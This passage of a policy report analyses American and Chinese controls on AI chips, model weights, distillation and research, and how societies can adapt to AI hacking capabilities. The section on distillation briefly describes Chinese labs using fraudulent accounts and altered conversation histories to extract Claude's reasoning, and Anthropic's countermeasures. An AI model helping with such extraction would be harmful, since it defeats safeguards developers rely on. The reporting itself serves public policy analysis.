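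Chip controls suit the goal of limiting frontier AI, but they do very little to contain a fixed level of capability, since a criminal group can rent the few chips it needs to run an open-weight model. The newest American rule on foreign data centres doesn't cover such a group, because it applies only when the centres supply Chinese companies with the equivalent of several hundred chips. Data centres abroad also use American chips to run Chinese models for anyone who wants them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's strength in chips and cloud services helps those models spread.

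### American policy from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, introduced the current controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, and from that November exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer was in another country. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. But it covered buying chips, and Chinese companies could still rent them.

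In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide system of licences for advanced chips, with different terms for different tiers of countries, and new controls on some model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if certain foreign customers wanted to rent compute to train a powerful model. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

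Policy on individual chips also changed direction. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

On 15 January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on a better chip, the H200. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they decide case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer, the buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half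 of those to customers in the United States. Because this cap is a ratio, China could buy more every year as long as Americans bought at least twice as many.

Renting chips overseas remained the largest legal gap. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, US officials were mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. On 19 November, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the aim was to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits on shipments.

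Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed. The chips eligible under the January policy score less than 21,000 each, so the threshold equals more than 570 of them. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above this level must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will use them, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves.

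### Smuggled and rented chips

Critics often cite smuggling as proof that chip controls don't work. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022.) The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

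Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first began with allegations in court cases and press investigations that almost 300,000 H100 equivalents in total had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of dealers on China's grey market by the volume each sold. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000. Both methods rely heavily on journalists' investigations, some of which describe the same chips, so the closeness of the results is less reassuring than it looks.

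Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs categories don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers. They claim that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, an estimate based partly on private supply-chain data.

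Controls can leak this badly and still have an effect. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Smuggling is also expensive. In one reported case, about 2,000 chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, which buyers would not have paid if they could easily have bought the chips legally.

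Renting chips abroad matters at least as much as smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including those they rented abroad. The world's total was about 20 million. Most of what Chinese companies could use came from Chinese-made chips and remote access, so a government that stopped all smuggling would still have left Chinese developers with a large supply.

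The November rule had consequences within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A policy aimed at China is therefore also hurting Malaysia and its neighbours. A gap remains, because a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

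### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, published *Recursive Self-Denial* on 2 December 2026. The paper is about whether Washington should close such gaps or profit from them. It estimates the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two American policies.

Under the transactional policy, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the US government enforces the limits on remote access, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. This doubles the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. After that, the result depends mainly on how many AI chips China can make.

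| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group says the government must stop smuggling and unregulated rental under either policy. It expects neither policy to be adopted in full. Fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries among Trump's advisers will probably lead to an inconsistent policy, under which China keeps pursuing self-reliance and the United States gets only part of the benefit of strictness. The figures in the table are therefore best read as the two ends of the range of possible outcomes.

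The ratio can also rise because the leader builds more compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that pairs export controls with expanding compute at home and with partners. If American construction slowed, the ratio would fall even if the controls were perfectly enforced.

Twelve times the compute does not make a country's models twelve times better. The estimates by Ho and colleagues of how capability grows with compute allow a rough conversion into time. If a policy raises the ratio from R₁ to R₂, then

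extra lag in months = 12 × k × ln(R₂ / R₁) / g

Here k is the gain in capability from more training compute, which they put at 0.168, and g is the yearly rise in frontier capability, about 0.55. Doubling the ratio from 6 to 12 adds about two and a half months to the lag. In 2030, the strict policy would add four and a half months if Chinese output stayed weak, and about two months if it grew strongly.

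This calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their compute to their largest training run. The value of k is very uncertain, and the calculation may understate the benefit because it leaves out the experiments that extra chips make possible. Still, it suggests that even strict controls delay a rival's best model by only months.

The effect on quantity is much larger. Doubling the ratio halves the number of copies of an equally demanding model that the rival can run relative to the leader. For an army that wants thousands of AI agents searching for flaws in foreign networks, or a company that wants to serve millions of customers, this reduction could matter more than a ten-week delay.

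### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls push China towards making its own chips, and that Washington would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American ones. This is plausible, because a company such as Huawei finds it hard to sell an inferior chip to customers who can buy Nvidia's. If Washington blocks sales of the better product, Huawei gains a guaranteed market and the revenue to improve its chips. Once China can supply itself, the United States can no longer threaten to cut it off. Huang is not a neutral judge, since Nvidia would earn a great deal from Chinese sales, but the argument doesn't depend on his neutrality.

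Advocates of controls reply that China would want self-reliance even without them. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted the imports. This is fairly good evidence that selling more chips would not make Beijing give up its own industry. But the controls may still have influenced Beijing's thinking, since they had been in place for nearly three years by then.

The other part of the reply is that China can't easily build a substitute while the controls also cover manufacturing equipment and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. David Feith, who supports controls and has written for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17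 times by 2027. Nvidia is growing fast, so Huawei's share could shrink even while its output rose. These comparisons support the view that chip controls work best alongside controls on the tools for making chips. But it was already in doubt in February 2025 whether the combination would hold back Chinese production. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* listed this that month among five assumptions on which American policy depended.

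In Rhodium's later figures, the benefit of strict controls by 2030 depends on this assumption. The scenarios combine each American policy with both weak and strong Chinese output. If Huang is completely right, so that strict controls cause strong output and a transactional policy keeps it weak, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. Strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead in 2027 but no additional lead by 2030, when China would also have an independent chip industry. If Chinese output doesn't respond to American policy at all, the strict policy leaves the United States further ahead in every case. Even if Huang is right, someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 can favour strict controls, though someone who expects a long competition has reason to worry about the years after that.

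China can also retaliate. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by a critic of the controls, notes that China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that the G7 and its partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but that China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. The Cairo Review essay puts the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no calculation, and the companies replaced some of the lost Chinese sales by selling to other customers who were also short of chips.

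### What would show that controls caused the lag

Chinese developers seem to be short of compute. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not keep up with demand for Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A popular service can run out of chips in any country, so the developers' release schedules are better evidence. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, did not release its next flagship model in November as planned, and the new rule could delay it until 2027.

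But one of the sources blamed the existing delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. In the meantime, Z.AI released a redesigned version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and said that it performed as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is accurate, the chip shortage is partly pushing Chinese developers to make better use of their chips.

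A shortage of compute could explain the whole Chinese lag. By the same conversion as before, a developer with a sixth of its rival's compute would trail by about six and a half months, and Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. The similar figures don't prove that compute caused the lag, because Rhodium's one-sixth ratio describes whole countries at a later date, and a developer that learns mainly by studying other companies' finished models would be some months behind even with unlimited chips.

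Other comparisons suggest that chips are only part of the explanation. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's, although Amazon has no shortage of chips. Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides' AI models as equal despite Western dominance in chips and cloud services. Beijing has also restricted chip imports, so American policy is not the only cause of China's chip shortage.

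CNAS (2025) predicted that the capability gap between the United States and China would widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. The gap has not clearly widened since, which is some evidence against the controls. But the prediction was not fairly tested, because Washington reopened sales of better chips in January 2026 and left renting chips largely legal until November.

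The November rule offers a better test. If compute is what holds Chinese developers back, those that rented heavily abroad should slow down after February 2027, and those with large clusters of Chinese-made chips should slow down less. The lag should also grow most in the skills that take the most compute to train. Researchers would need to account for how many licences BIS grants. They would also need to account for which developers depended on distillation, because American companies have been tightening their safeguards against it over the same months. If Moonshot keeps releasing a major model every six months without its overseas chips, it will be hard to argue that the controls are causing much of the lag.

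### Slowing down at home

Some advocates of strict controls want to slow China's AI development as well as widen the US lead. They think that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, and that developers should slow down if this becomes dangerous. According to Rhodium Group's summary of the position of Anthropic and others, the United States can slow its own development only if China does too.

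Suppose, for example, the leader is six months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If the leader halves its speed to test its systems more carefully, the rival catches up in a year. If controls also slow the rival by a quarter, catching up takes two years. If both countries halve their speed, the leader can continue the extra testing for as long as it likes without losing its lead.

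The word "only" is too strong, however. A country that might lose control of its own AI benefits from testing it properly, whether or not a rival is close behind. Leaders who refuse to slow down alone must believe that falling behind is worse than the accident they risk, and that belief depends as much on their view of the rival as on their view of AI. A rival that relies on imitating the leader would also slow down to some extent when the leader did, even without any controls.

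Slowing a rival doesn't make it more careful. A Chinese developer with fewer chips might use all of them to keep up and leave none for safety tests. The Cairo Review essay warns that controls have already obstructed international work on AI safety, and that safeguards can't be global without China. Belfield proposes using chips to secure an international agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if international inspectors certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. China would have a reason to join while it needed foreign chips, but that reason would weaken as its own production grew.

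Chip controls also don't require American developers to slow down. These developers compete with one another as well as with China, and each could use a longer national lead to build more powerful systems sooner. Washington would have to limit the speed of its own companies too, or the months it gained from the controls might not go to safety testing.

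## Restricting models and know-how

A developer that is short of chips can save a lot of computing by starting from someone else's results. To prevent this, a government could act against the theft of model weights, their publication, distillation through a paid service, or the publication of research. These measures apply to different people, and some do much more damage than others when they fail.

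| Target | Who must comply | What officials can observe | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Developers, who must secure their computers and vet their staff | Break-ins, if the developer notices them | One thief has the whole model and will probably keep it secret |
| Publication of weights | Every developer with a good enough model, in every country | The release, but only once it has happened | Anyone can download the model, permanently |
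| Distillation through a paid service | Companies that sell access to strong models | Accounts, payments and patterns of requests, with those companies' help | The rival has some extra training data, and the company can block the next attempt |
| Publication of research | Thousands of researchers and their employers | Papers, but few of the experiments behind them | Everyone knows one more method, which they still have to make work |

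Export law does little to prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing rules. A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and the stolen copy would fall behind as better models were developed. But the state could use it to generate unlimited training data without the owner knowing.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Tech Policy Press points out that a foreign customer who uses a closed model gains access to a capability across the border without possessing the technology. The June 2026 order against Anthropic raised the question of whether export law covers such access.

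The Commerce Department gave the order in a private letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department fairly often sends chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the department's authority, at least over foreigners inside the United States. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a customer who sends a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

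The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but Harvard Law Review compares a model to an ordinary program. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The comparison is weaker for a customer who is collecting millions of answers to train a rival model, but the order did not distinguish such customers from others. The department withdrew the order in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The withdrawal left the legal question open.

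The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have provided a clearer legal basis by creating a control category for model weights. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the category excluded open-weight models, as well as closed ones trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Where controls on open-weight models lose force

The exclusion of open weights let a company escape the licence requirement by giving its model to everyone, but such a requirement works only while someone still controls the item. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose that control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

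Before a developer releases a model's weights, a government can restrict the chips used for training, transfers of the weights, and access to any American models the developer wants to distil. Afterwards it has little left to license. It could still pressure hosting companies, and Lawfare mentions making them liable for hosting Chinese models. Such pressure would inconvenience ordinary customers, but it would not affect hosting companies in other countries or criminal groups with their own chips.

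The R Street Institute, an American think tank, goes further and says export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. This claim is too strong, because a company that sells access to its model can refuse customers without controlling anything physical.

An American ban on publishing weights would also apply only to American developers. A commentary in Just Security warns that a ban would probably not slow China, but would lead foreign users of open models to choose Chinese ones. Because the best open-weight model is already Chinese, a ban would currently do very little to limit what criminals can use.

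### Free speech and the exemption for research

The First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech, might also rule out a ban. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks a publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. One reason for the distinction is that researchers read algorithms to learn ideas, but nobody learns much from reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Mark and Scher still regard limits on open release as a prior restraint.

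The courts never settled whether encryption code is speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights are. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections in film censorship in 1965: the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and carry the burden of proof. A licensing office for weights could follow the same procedure, but it would need evidence of danger soon after a developer applied.

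Research has an older and broader protection from restriction. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required secrecy, the government was to classify the work. The international control lists similarly exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm arms research institute.

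Most AI methods would escape control even without the exemption. SIPRI explains that controls on technical knowledge apply only to information that a listed product requires to reach its controlled performance. A general learning algorithm rarely qualifies because it has so many other uses. Companies' decisions not to publish are therefore the main barrier to the spread of frontier training methods.

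*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments might use to enforce limits on AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident inspectors and review of papers before publication. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

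Other features of AI research make enforcement easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need large clusters to find out which ones work at scale. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough to monitor. Scher speculates that a ban could cut the effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

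These proposals assume an international agreement to halt development. Without one, a government that censored its researchers would not slow foreign researchers much, and its own would lose the criticism and collaboration that come with publishing.

### Wassenaar's intrusion software entry

Governments have already tried to restrict exports of hacking software. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added an entry to its control list on "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to take data or seize control. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The entry covered the tools for creating, delivering and commanding such software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

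Defenders need much of the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code that exploits it to convince the manufacturer, which may be abroad, that the flaw is real. When BIS proposed an American version of the entry in May 2015, security companies objected that they would need licences to report flaws to foreign manufacturers, or even to discuss them with their own foreign staff. BIS never put that version into force. The same year, HP withdrew from a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to find flaws in phones, because the new export rules made taking part too complicated.

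In 2017 the member states exempted reporting software flaws and responding to cyber attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing. It is hard to say how much spyware the listing stopped. Italy, a member, restricted sales by the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. But a licence requirement restrains exporters only if the government is willing to refuse licences. Israel, which is not a member but has its own licensing system, approved sales by NSO Group to governments that used the company's spyware against journalists.

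A listing for AI models that are good at hacking would have the same problem, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Officials would need to include exemptions for defensive work from the start. They would also have trouble detecting violations. SIPRI notes that model weights almost always cross borders as data, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. It adds that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters.

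SIPRI suggests listing specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, and extending controls on military buyers to more high-risk destinations. Controls on buyers would interfere less with defensive research than a general ban on a type of model, but they can't work for a model anyone can download.

### The campaign against distillation

Distillation through a paid service is easier to restrict than publication, because the rival has to keep sending requests to a few companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that Chinese firms had targeted the leading American models since at least late 2024, using fraudulent accounts and proxy services that hid who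 was asking. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

Anthropic published its own figures the same month, attributing campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted more than 151 million exchanges associated with Alibaba from May to July, and more than 23 million with Moonshot. Its count for DeepSeek, 12.1 million, covers only 14 days. The daily averages are about 1.6 million exchanges for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek and 250,000 for Moonshot.

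For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. This evidence does not come from an American company or agency. Reuters adds that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. Anthropic also accepts it as legitimate, but objects to companies doing it covertly and on a large scale to copy its models' abilities.

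Washington accused these companies more readily than it punished them. It had considered blacklisting DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. By mid-October the government had neither blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers over distillation nor issued a general policy on it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

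American companies therefore did most of the restricting. Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. It reported in October that distillers could now collect 90% to 99% less data, and that its filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. But the agencies said that Chinese firms had also targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, so a firm that Anthropic shuts out may turn to the rival with the weakest safeguards.

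No one has measured how much distillation helped Chinese developers to catch up. Anthropic has blamed it for the narrowing gap, but Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was also using it to argue for tighter export controls. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation helped. If each contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Yet developers need far less data to teach a trained model to reason than to train it in the first place. In 2025 DeepSeek taught several small models to reason with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger model R1.

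Anthropic counted more than six times as many requests from Alibaba as from Moonshot, but Moonshot made the better model, so the amount of copying can't be the whole explanation. The safeguards and the new limits on compute have stalled flagship models at DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, but could have trained it on answers collected earlier, so the models Chinese developers release in 2027 will be better evidence.

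Even if American companies protected their models completely, Moonshot's open-weight models could still help other developers catch up. Developers can distil these models on their own computers, where nobody can watch them.

### Weighing open release

Open models help users who need privacy and researchers who study safety, and they give customers an alternative to a few large companies. They matter especially to countries that can't afford to train their own. The Just Security commentary argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws, though they will depend on a foreign developer for the next version. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) adds that restricting access may favour the largest AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

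Against these benefits, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that release is irreversible. A developer that waits can still publish next month, so there is some value in keeping the choice open. Suppose that open release is worth B a month to society and that further tests would take m months. The model has a probability p of causing net harm H, and the tests would catch a dangerous model with probability q. Waiting is worthwhile if

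q × p × H > m × B

If the benefit is £20 million a month and the tests take two months, waiting costs £40 million. If the model has a 5% chance of causing £2 billion of harm and the tests catch half of all dangerous models, waiting prevents £50 million of harm on average, so it is just worth it.

H should include only the harm that this release adds. If an equally capable open model is already available, a criminal can use that one, so H is close to zero. The benefits of another release are smaller too, but they may easily exceed the added harm. A restriction therefore does the most good on the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, and does very little good once several such models are available.

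This supports testing before release more than a general ban. A writer in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Testers would have to remove an open model's safeguards first, because some users will do so. A model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests would fail the test.

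### China's draft controls and two-sided restriction

The first open model to reach a dangerous level may well be Chinese, as Kimi K3.1 Pro arguably was for hacking, so Beijing's policy on publishing models matters at least as much as Washington's. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some took as a promise to keep publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing is pursuing both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

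Open release benefits China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent, and undercutting American companies' prices. It also suits developers with few chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, since the state already monitors the internet closely, but a serious risk of cyber attacks on Chinese interests could end it. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop releases, and infers that officials did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

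On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not offering them to foreigners through a website or app. It would exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reports. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of the draft.

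The draft weakens an important argument for accepting diffusion, which is that controls are pointless because a developer in another country will always publish. So far one has, but only because Beijing allowed it. No other country is close to training frontier models independently, so if Washington and Beijing both restricted publication, they could prevent the open release of frontier models for some time. Researchers in other countries could still share papers, but they could not replace those models.

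However, the two governments are restricting different things for different reasons. The American measures aim mostly to slow China, while the Chinese draft would give Beijing a say over which technologies leave the country. Neither yet stops a developer from publishing a model that is good at hacking. If one country stopped publishing models, the other would also be tempted to continue, because its models would attract the users the first had abandoned. Even a joint restriction would become harder to maintain as training costs fell, but it could delay the first open model to reach a new level of danger, perhaps by a year or more.

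## Defensive measures that prepare for spread

Even if Washington and Beijing delayed the next dangerous open model by a year, it would still arrive, and the delay would help mainly if people used it to prepare. Toner recommends planning on this basis, and accepts that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them. Showing that a ban would not work does nothing to stop these attacks, as Toner points out, yet many supporters of open models end their argument there.

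### Toner's adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. A government can lengthen it by delaying the spread, for example by persuading developers to keep new frontier models private for a while, or by getting an earlier warning. For the earlier warning, Toner favours uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

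Developers can also give warning themselves. In August 2026, before releasing a new model, OpenAI told the public that the model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower.

Defences succeed in time only if

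D ≤ B

where D is the time needed to put them in place and B is the length of the buffer. Suppose a government learns of a new hacking capability 5 months before criminals will have it, and its hospitals and power companies need 10 months to prepare. If they start at once, they finish 5 months too late. A restriction that adds 6 months makes the buffer 11 months long, but achieves nothing lasting if the hospitals and power companies don't use it. The government meets the condition only if it combines the restriction with the defensive work, and then it has a month to spare. Five more months of warning could replace the restriction, and so could a way of doing the work in half the time.

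Defences that miss the deadline can still prevent much of the damage. If organisations complete their repairs at a steady rate, the total exposure after the capability spreads is

E = (D − B)² / (2 × D)

E is measured in months of full exposure, in which nobody has made any repairs. If the organisations in the example start repairs when the warning comes, E is 1.25 months. If they wait until criminals have the capability, B is zero and E is 5 months. Starting promptly therefore avoids three quarters of the damage, even without a restriction. The formula assumes that attackers choose their targets at random, so it underestimates the damage if they use AI to search for organisations that haven't made repairs.

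### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort defensive measures by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation reduces the damage from a capability that has already spread. The paper compares these two approaches to climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

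Avoidance measures make harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, social media companies can make it harder to flood voters with AI-generated propaganda by checking that accounts belong to real people. Punishing offenders is also avoidance, because its main purpose is to deter others. Defence measures reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. When a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, training and warning tools can keep the staff from handing over their passwords. Remedies limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. If attackers shut down part of a power grid, spare equipment and a rehearsed repair plan can bring the electricity back sooner.

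A government that has too little time to carry out one kind of measure may still have time for another. Adaptation also leaves more room for legitimate use than restricting what models can do. Removing virology from a model may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease.

There is little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Companies have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyber attacks, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage.

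Bengio and colleagues also warn that one weak point can undermine preparations elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with well-protected computers is still vulnerable if its electricity supplier is poorly protected.

Spending on such work is small by the AI industry's standards. AISI's grants for protecting society's systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage to the fact that everyone shares the benefits of a safer society, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. AI developers also bear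 only part of the cost when their products cause harm. Governments can change these incentives by paying for defences themselves, promising to buy them, or making companies liable for more of the damage.

### AISI's hacking tests in 2026

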